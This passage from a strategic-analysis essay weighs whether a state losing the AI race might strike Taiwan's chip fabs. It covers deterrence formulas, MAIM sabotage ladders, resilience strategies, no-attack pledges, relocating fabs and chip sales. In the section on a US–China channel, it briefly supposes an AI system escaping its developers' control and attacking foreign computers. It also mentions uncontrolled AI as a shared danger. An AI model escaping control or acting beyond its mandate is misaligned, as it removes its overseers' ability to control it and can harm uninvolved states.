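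Each method looks more promising alone than as part of an attack in which everything has to work. Suppose China has 100 launchers and submarines hidden on the roads or at sea, and the United States has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the failures are independent, the chance of destroying all 100 is about 37 per cent. To have a 99 per cent chance of destroying them all, the United States would need a 99.99 per cent chance against each one. The failures wouldn't be independent, though, because one software error could make the attack fail against every launcher of the same type.

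*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a first strike breaks even:

V = (I + (1 − π)·D) / π

Here V is the value of a successful strike to the attacker, I is the cost of acting, π is the chance of success, and D is the harm if the strike fails and the victim retaliates. If D is 1,000 and I is zero, a strike with a 37 per cent chance of success is worthwhile only if V is above about 1,700, which is more than the value of avoiding a nuclear war. The threshold falls to about 111 if π is 90 per cent, and to about 10 if π is 99 per cent.

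A president who trusted a 99 per cent estimate might therefore be tempted to attack. But Fearon and Winter-Levy both stress that nobody could test the attack in advance. A simulation can only include the Chinese submarines, decoys and secret procedures that the Americans know about.

Experts also disagree about whether an attack that destroyed most of China's nuclear weapons would be worth anything. Many academics think that if even 10 per cent of the warheads got through, the damage would be so great that destroying the rest would hardly matter. American governments have long held that losing two cities is much better than losing 20, and that being able to limit the damage makes American threats more believable. Few presidents would choose to lose two cities, but one who thought war was coming anyway might strike first to avoid losing 20. Chinese leaders therefore have reason to worry about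 American improvements that fall well short of making a perfect first strike possible.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds the AGI race more dangerous than a nuclear standoff because a state that waits may lose everything, without the fear of retaliation that protects it in a standoff. This follows from the model's assumption that the winner would dominate the loser completely. If China could still retaliate against a superintelligent America, the race would be much more like a standoff.

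### How long a lead would have to be

Such a lead is often called a decisive strategic advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes it as a lead that the winner could keep indefinitely and use to gain a lasting advantage over the whole world.

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years might be enough for a decisive military advantage, or even a few months if AI began improving itself very quickly. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with better technology defeated Iraq's huge army in a 100-hour ground war and lost only 292 people. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition might not have attacked if Iraq had been able to destroy New York.

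Delaney gives about a 70 per cent chance that Chinese leaders would expect to lose nearly all their power if the United States alone had superintelligence. His reason for doubt is that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. He also distinguishes an advantage that would let the United States win from one that would let it win with almost no losses. If China kept even a few warheads, the United States might be able to defeat it but still choose not to.

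The other contributors to the Kreps collection disagree about which stage of the race is most dangerous. Kreps worries most about the years before AGI, when governments can't tell what their rivals have. She thinks faster and more open progress could be safer. Miles Brundage thinks the speed itself is the danger. In 2025 he expected that AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Karl Mueller doesn't expect AGI before the 2030s, and thinks economies and armed forces would take more than a few years to absorb it.

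Slower AI progress looks safer for nuclear forces because it gives the weaker side time to adapt. Openness would help, as Kreps says, but if China learned that a rival would soon be able to find its submarines, it would still need time to respond.

A lead of a few months, roughly what American companies have now, probably wouldn't be enough to disarm China, because the United States would still have to launch satellites, build interceptors and put drones in the sea. A lead of five or ten years that also spread to American factories could be enough, especially if China did little in response. Pimpale puts the arrival of cheap military hardware in the mid-2030s, so China would have several years to prepare even under the most detailed case for the danger.

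### Cheaper answers than attacking Taiwan

A state that feared for its nuclear weapons could respond by improving them. According to *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026), China, Russia and the United States are already upgrading their arsenals. Improving them would cost far less than attacking Taiwan, which could cost China around a tenth of its GDP in a year. By comparison, the United States spends well under 1 per cent of its GDP on its nuclear forces.

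More warheads would help China most against a moderately good American attack. In the report's first example, an American attack stops 95 per cent of China's 620 warheads and 31 get through. If the attack stopped 99 per cent, China would need 3,100 warheads for 31 to get through, and at 99.9 per cent it would need 31,000. Pimpale likewise expects a larger arsenal to work for a while, until the side with better AI can counter each new missile more cheaply than its rival can build it.

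An arsenal with several ways to deliver warheads would be harder to defeat. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, recommend such an arsenal for the United States, and the same reasoning applies to China. They write from Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and warn that replacing old systems is slow. Building the first of America's new missile submarines will take about 11 years, and even modest changes to a warhead usually take ten. They also admit that preparing many new kinds of attack could start an arms race.

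Some of these measures could cause the nuclear war they were meant to prevent. A government that hid a bomb in an American city would have to trust whoever guarded it, and the Americans would probably treat its discovery as an act of war. Mobile launchers have more accidents when they drive faster. Governments that fear an attack on their command systems may also remove some of the steps needed to launch a counterattack, according to Fakti's *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), a summary of the *Foreign Affairs* article, and this would leave fewer chances for somebody to notice a mistake.

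Launching on warning is probably the quickest measure, since China already has the silos and is building the warning system. If it added a 0.5 per cent chance of accidental nuclear war each year, the total over ten years would be about 5 per cent, as high as the risk that stopped Chinese leaders from attacking the fabs in one of the earlier examples. But launch on warning, unlike a missile strike on Taiwan, is something they could reverse if relations improved.

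More submarines, tunnels and decoys would protect China's nuclear deterrent directly, with less risk than launching on warning or attacking Taiwan. Destroying the fabs would only slow the AI that might threaten the deterrent, and could start a war in which American forces bombed Chinese launchers. A Chinese government worried mainly about its nuclear weapons would therefore have little reason to attack Taiwan before trying these other measures. It would have more reason if it already believed that no improvement to its nuclear forces could keep up with American AI.

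### Recognising the last moment

China's leaders could safely wait only if they had enough warning to respond. Suppose the United States needed five years from the first visible construction to finish a system that threatened China's deterrent, and China needed three years to build enough new launchers to defeat it. China could wait two years after construction became visible before it started building launchers. If AI cut the American time to two years, China would have to start a year before construction became visible.

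China would notice some American preparations, such as thousands of new interceptors in orbit or large numbers of drones near its submarine bases. It might not notice software that found mobile launchers in images American satellites had already taken. Winter-Levy thinks this kind of hidden progress could create a dangerous period in which one side had an advantage and the other didn't know it. Even then, the American president would have to believe the software's results and be willing to start a nuclear war based on them.

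AI development has no clear threshold either. Delaney notes that the United States could increase its computing power little by little, so that no single step seemed worth a war. He considers AI systems that speed up their own development a possible red line, but even that could happen gradually. Chinese intelligence would probably notice if it took months or years, but a sudden breakthrough might leave no time to respond.

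Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in a given year that the United States is about to gain the ability to disarm China. Suppose also that Chinese intelligence would detect this 80 per cent of the time, but would raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of other years. About seven alarms in ten would be false, but an alarm would still raise Chinese leaders' estimate of the danger from 5 to about 30 per cent. In the example at the start of this section, they would then accept a 6.3 per cent risk of nuclear war, up from 1.6 per cent.

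Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis. AI makes such fears harder to dispel, because inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can measure what a program can do. The same uncertainty could lead each government to think it would win a war.

If China's leaders became alarmed late, though, attacking the fabs would be less useful, because most of the important chips might already be in American data centres. If the strike's chance of saving China had fallen from 20 to 2 per cent, they would accept only a 0.3 per cent risk of nuclear war to attempt it. They would have more reason to disperse their missiles and put them on alert, or to consider attacking the data centres, than to bomb Taiwan.

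## Strategies for keeping a losing state from attacking

A state that is losing the AI race has reason to strike Taiwan's fabs when the expected gain exceeds the expected harm. In the earlier formula, the expected gain is s × V, where s is the chance that the strike keeps the state from losing the race and V is the value its leaders place on avoiding that loss. Threats of retaliation raise the expected harm, but most of the strategies analysts have proposed for the AI race would reduce the expected gain instead.

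In the invented example, a desperate government with s at 0.2 and V at 1,000 attacks unless it thinks the chance of nuclear war is above 19.6 per cent. Halving either s or V lowers this threshold to 9.6 per cent. Conventional punishment would have to be 26 times as painful to have the same effect.

| Proposal | What it would change for the losing power |
|---|---|
| Threatening sabotage (MAIM) | Lower s, because it could stop its rival in other ways |
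| Making AI harder to cripple (AGI Rideout) | Lower s, because a strike would do less damage |
| Mutual restraint | Lower V, because losing would be less frightening |
| Moving fabs out of Taiwan | Lower s, but perhaps also a lower risk of American intervention |
| Selling chips to China | Lower s, because a strike would cut off China's own imports |

### Threatening to sabotage the leader

The best-known proposal is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

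An American company might have thousands of AI systems design their own successors without human help, which Hendrycks calls an "intelligence recursion". If Chinese leaders detected this, they would interfere with the project, mildly at first, and then increase the pressure until the company stopped or Washington agreed to inspections. American leaders who expected that response would have less reason to let the company start. The same would apply with the countries reversed.

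The interference would follow an escalation ladder:

1. Spies find out what the rival project is doing.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly spoil its training runs or tamper with the fabs that make its chips.
3. Open cyberattacks disrupt its data centres or their power supply.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy data centres.
5. The conflict widens to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

At each step, the other side has a chance to back down.

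MAIM could help Taiwan by giving a losing power an alternative to bombing the fabs. Such a strike works best years before the end of the race, when nobody knows who will win. A government confident that it could still stop its rival in the last few months could wait. If Chinese leaders thought later sabotage had an even chance of working, an early strike would add only about half as much to their chances, which would halve s.

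Chip factories are potential targets. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their reply to critics, that a powerful state could interrupt the fragile supply of top AI chips for months or even years. Hendrycks and colleagues treat Taiwan as a dangerous chokepoint and want more chip production in the United States.

### Where to draw the line

*Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares the proposal with seven conditions for successful deterrence. MIRI studies the dangers of advanced AI, but the essay gives only its author's view. Three of the conditions concern the red line, the act that would trigger sabotage. A rival must be unable to reach its goal without crossing the line, other governments must be able to see when it does, and everyone must know where the line is.

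An intelligence recursion is a poor red line by these standards. It comes very late, when ordinary automated programming may be only a short step from a weapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. It can also arrive gradually. A company could let AI do 60 per cent of its research, then 70, then 80, with no obvious point for a rival to act. Even the company's engineers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do.

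Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, under most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to interfere. They also argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid.

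The power-grid comparison only partly answers the objection. Everyone would notice a national blackout, so the uncertainty is about how Washington would respond, but Beijing might not know whether a recursion had happened.

MIRI suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Outsiders can see both far more easily than they can judge a model's abilities. But an earlier line could put Taiwan in more danger. If China adopted such a line on its own, it could find grounds for attacking TSMC years before superintelligence existed, when an attack would be most useful. The earlier line would be safer for Taiwan if the US and China first agreed on how many chips each could have.

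### Seeing what a rival is doing

Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to check the location of AI chips and to use AI to help inspect each other's data centres. MIRI points out that the plan is circular, because states would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they wouldn't know when to carry out the threat. The reply is that a government can start with ordinary spying and minor sabotage, and use the pressure to bargain for more access.

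Inspections would reduce false alarms, which would make each remaining alarm stronger evidence of danger. In the previous section's example, Chinese intelligence raises an alarm in 13.5 per cent of years, and each alarm lifts the estimated danger to about 30 per cent. If inspections cut the false-alarm rate from 10 to 2 per cent, alarms would come in only about 6 per cent of years, but each would lift the estimate to 68 per cent. This is an improvement if leaders use a reliable warning to negotiate, as Hendrycks and Khoja hope. The benefit is less clear if leaders have already decided to strike once they are sure.

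### How much sabotage could achieve

Sabotage would probably slow an AI project without stopping it. MIRI notes that a developer can return to an earlier copy of a model if someone spoils its training. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment machines, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. In tabletop exercises on superintelligence, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotage each other, and both carry on more slowly. (The author of the essay admits that this is a limited sample.)

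Oscar Delaney of IAPS roughly estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power, a 60 per cent chance that it would then attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. These are one analyst's guesses, but they show that a plan can be unlikely to succeed even when each step it depends on is more likely than not.

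A six-month delay would matter a great deal if the American lead were only a few months. But China would gain little if American sabotage delayed Chinese projects just as long.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, doubts that either country could destroy enough of the other's AI industry. He argues that neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This argument applies to data centres in Virginia but not to Taiwan's main fabs, which stand at a few sites within range of China's short-range missiles. If China can't stop American AI by attacking data centres, the fabs become a more attractive target.

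### Whether the threat would itself cause a war

Soon after MAIM was published, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that it might not deter a determined rival. They reasoned that a country that stops its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it might as well continue and risk sabotage.

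They also feared that each government would watch the other's laboratories with near-paranoia and attack because it misread what it saw. Mazarr adds that Cold War nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on each side being ready to strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the dangers the critics describe come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They intend MAIM to hold only for some years, until governments have better ways to check on each other. They also say MAIM shouldn't have to work like nuclear deterrence. Wildeford and Delaney had objected that a victim might not know who had sabotaged it, but a company that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back even if it can't identify the saboteur.

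Proponents of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) are right that a frightened government might attack with or without a doctrine. But they also expect governments to become more willing to accept attacks on AI projects as self-defence, which would be bad for Taiwan. China could describe a missile strike on Hsinchu as one more step on a recognised escalation ladder, and governments reluctant to impose sanctions would have a better excuse not to. MAIM would be less dangerous for Taiwan if both sides ruled out attacks on fabs and threatened only the AI projects that worried them.

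### Making the industry harder to cripple

RAND's alternative aims to help the United States survive the race whatever its course, but doesn't offer a plan for winning it or slowing it down. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take inspiration from the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They recommend making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter a rival's fast-changing AI-enabled weapons.

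*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned blog review, credits the strategy with rejecting preventive attacks on AI infrastructure, because these could themselves set off a catastrophe. It also criticizes Frelinger and Mueller for never settling on a working definition of AGI. This matters less for Rideout than it would for MAIM, since a country can make its industry more resilient without deciding when AGI has arrived.

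Resilience would lower s, because an attack would do less lasting damage. The military half of the strategy would also lower V for the country that adopted it. If American forces could cope with Chinese weapons designed by AI, an American president would have less to fear from losing the race and less reason to bomb Chinese data centres. A Chinese version of Rideout might protect Taiwan more than an American one, because it would make Chinese leaders less afraid of American superintelligence. The Chinese version would include the submarines and decoys discussed earlier.

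The chip supply is the hardest part of the industry to protect because TSMC can't hide its fabs, whereas a company can keep copies of a model in several places. If customers already install nearly every AI processor they can get, a reserve of finished processors would add little to the total left after a strike, since each one in a warehouse would mean one fewer in a data centre.

Shortening the recovery looks more useful. Nvidia could adapt its designs to Samsung's or Intel's process in advance, instead of spending the first year after an attack doing so. Governments could also help build more packaging plants abroad and agree on visas for TSMC's engineers. If these measures cut the recovery from four years to two, a strike would give China half as much time.

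Protecting data centres could make China more likely to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja want AI projects to stay vulnerable so that each side can stop the other if necessary. They would take a rival's decision to harden its projects and refuse inspections as a sign of belligerent intentions, and China might too. China would also lose the option of last-minute sabotage, which gives it a reason to wait. In the example, losing that option would undo the halving of s and raise the deterrent risk from 9.6 back to 19.6 per cent.

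To protect Taiwan, the US would be wise to make its own chip supply more resilient first, and to be cautious about making its most advanced AI projects impossible to attack.

### Promising not to attack

Mazarr proposes a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would work together on dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also show restraint in using its new AI capabilities, so that China didn't expect them to be used against it. It would back up these promises with good intelligence, continued investment in AI, and resilience much like the kind Frelinger and Mueller recommend.

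If China believed the promises of restraint, V, the value its leaders place on avoiding defeat, would fall. Suppose that value is 1,000 if the winner is hostile and 50 if it is restrained. If Chinese leaders see a 25 per cent chance that the United States would be restrained, a 14.9 per cent risk of nuclear war is enough to deter them from attacking. If they see a 75 per cent chance, a 5.4 per cent risk is enough.

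A state can't bind itself not to use power it will have later, as Fearon pointed out in 1995. Mazarr concedes that the United States and China trust each other too little for promises alone to solve this problem. Delaney mentions a technical remedy in the IAPS essay. American developers could train their AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. But Washington might not want to limit itself this way, and Beijing would need a way to check that the AI really had the rule.

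Mazarr relies less on trust than on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields. If he is right, the commitment problem is much milder. In Fearon's model, with the earlier discount factor of 0.95, the declining state does better to wait if the rising state's chance of winning a war will increase only from 50 per cent this year to 52 per cent next year, however little damage the war would do. A slow shift also gives the two sides time to adjust their bargain.

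But his strategy protects Taiwan less if progress comes suddenly, or if Chinese leaders think it will. They would also notice that a promise to leave AI projects alone favours whoever is ahead, and would probably want something in return for accepting it, such as more chips or access to American data centres.

Hostile governments can keep a narrow promise not to attack particular facilities. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992, including after the Kargil war. A US–China agreement about AI would have to mention chip factories explicitly, because Taiwan's fabs are not on either country's undisputed territory. China would object to wording that treated Taiwan as a separate country, but a pledge covering fabs "wherever they are" might avoid that objection.

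### When a shared danger helps

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would gain by cooperating. In the simplest version, cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the United States and China sabotage each other instead. Cooperation can become possible when the model includes dangers to both countries, such as an AI that nobody controls.

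Invented payoffs show how. Suppose that a shared danger costs each side 3 points unless both hold back.

| Outcome for one side | No shared danger | With shared danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| It sabotages and the rival holds back | 5 | 2 |
| It holds back and the rival sabotages | 0 | −3 |
| Both sabotage | 1 | −2 |

In the first column, sabotage is always the better choice. In the second, a government does better to hold back if it expects its rival to hold back, and to sabotage otherwise, so peace depends on what each government expects of the other. If the shared danger took away only 1 point, sabotaging a peaceful rival would still bring 4 points instead of 3, so the danger wouldn't change anyone's behaviour.

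The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes something like that last case. It argues that Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe but fear the other side getting it first even more, so each has an incentive to launch an unfinished system. RAND has also published a mathematical model in which governments weigh the advantage of being first against dangers such as uncontrolled AI. All three analyses depend on whether leaders would fear unsafe AI more than a rival getting it first, which is unknown.

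Repeating a Prisoner's Dilemma often encourages cooperation, because a player can punish selfish behaviour in the next round. Root, however, finds that repetition makes the AI race worse. One plausible reason is that a country that wins decisively might never face another round.

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject negotiated limits altogether, arguing from AI's potential to greatly increase a state's power. That potential is a good reason to expect both countries to resist limits on AI itself, but it is a weaker argument against a promise not to bomb chip factories, because such a promise would leave both free to develop AI as fast as they liked.

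### The US–China channel

Talks could change what each government expects of the other. At their meeting in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi discussed AI and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS (2026). In September the two governments agreed on an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Some Chinese experts support such talks. An article published by Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies centre at Tsinghua University, called for making AI safety an important topic at high-level meetings, because AI-enabled cyberattacks or biological research in one country could endanger others.

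A US–China channel for discussing AI incidents would be most useful after an accident. If an American AI system escaped its developers' control and attacked Chinese computers, a quick explanation from Washington might stop Beijing from treating the attack as an act of war. Regular talks could also help Chinese leaders judge whether an American breakthrough was as threatening as it looked.

After a strike on the fabs, the two governments would have to discuss missiles, naval movements and a ceasefire. A channel run by technology officials would be of little use for this unless it also reached military commanders and both leaders. Even a military hotline helps only if both sides are willing to use it. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina.

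### Moving fabs out of Taiwan

Every fab that the United States can supply and run without Taiwan makes a strike on Taiwan's factories less useful, as the earlier example of the two sides' computing power showed. This is the strongest practical argument for building fabs in the United States, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend.

A United States that needed Taiwan less might also be less willing to fight for it, so dispersal may lower both s and q, the chance that a strike would end in nuclear war. Suppose new American fabs cut s from 0.2 to 0.1, which lowers the desperate government's threshold from 19.6 to 9.6 per cent. If its estimate of q also fell by half, from 25 to 12.5 per cent, it would still hold back, but if the estimate fell by two-thirds, to about 8 per cent, it would attack. Dispersal therefore protects the fabs as long as it reduces the value of a strike about as fast as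 it reduces the fear of American intervention.

Building more TSMC fabs in Arizona would probably reduce the incentive to attack Taiwan's fabs more than it would weaken America's commitment to defend the island. The value of a strike depends almost entirely on how many of America's chips those fabs make. Washington also has reasons to defend Taiwan that are unrelated to chips, including its position near Japan and the worries of other allies. American leaders threatened war over Taiwan's outlying islands in the 1950s, decades before TSMC existed.

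Moving the best fabs out of Taiwan would help less against an invasion than against an attack on the fabs. A Chinese government that wanted to rule Taiwan would still want to after the fabs had moved, and any loss of American interest in the island would make an invasion look safer. Dispersal could therefore make an attack on the fabs less likely but an invasion slightly more likely. That is a real objection for Taiwan, which would suffer from either. Washington could reduce the problem by delivering the delayed air-defence weapons while the new fabs were being built, so that Beijing didn't mistake dispersal for a weaker commitment to Taiwan.

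Dispersal might also lead China to attack sooner. A Chinese planner who expected s to fall from 0.2 to 0.1 over several years would have a reason to strike before it did. Announcements made long before the plants can run are the most dangerous, because China learns that its opportunity is closing while the United States is still just as dependent on Taiwan. Slow construction limits this effect in any one year, as the earlier section on computing power explained. Packaging plants and designs adapted to other foundries could be ready sooner than new fabs, so they would shorten the dangerous period.

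### Selling chips to China

Cutting China off from advanced chips preserves the American lead, but also gives China less to lose from destroying the fabs. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation set in 2026 with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. When the American team blocked all chip exports to China, the moderator said the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had risen. This was one moderator's judgement in one game, so it illustrates the argument but is not evidence for it.

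The estimates for 2026 put the American advantage in computing power at about 11 to 1 by the end of the year if China imported no chips, and at 5.4 to 1 if a strike had destroyed the fabs in January. If Washington let China buy about 2.3 million H100 equivalents that would otherwise have gone to American data centres, roughly a tenth of Nvidia's output for the year, the ratio without a strike would also be 5.4 to 1. A strike would then no longer narrow the gap by the end of the year, because China would lose its imports too.

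Washington would give up in peacetime the same relative advantage that it would lose in a strike. But it would avoid a war and have far more computing power, about 26.6 million H100 equivalents instead of 14 million. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely a strike is. If a strike is very unlikely, halving the American advantage every year gives up a lot for a little more safety.

Selling chips to China could also leave the United States as the losing power. In late 2026, Chinese models were only months behind American ones even though China had far fewer chips, so a large increase in its supply might put a Chinese company ahead. The American government might then consider the attacks on Chinese data centres that Stokes wants it to plan for.

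Selling chips to China also protects Taiwan's factories only while China expects more deliveries. Chips that have already arrived would survive an attack on Taiwan, so China could build up its stock for a few years and then attack. Monthly licences would keep more of China's future supply at risk than one large shipment would. They would also let Washington adjust sales in small steps, the kind of bargaining that can prevent war in Fearon's model. But if Washington suddenly ended the sales, Chinese leaders would lose their reason for restraint just as they concluded that the United States meant to leave them behind.
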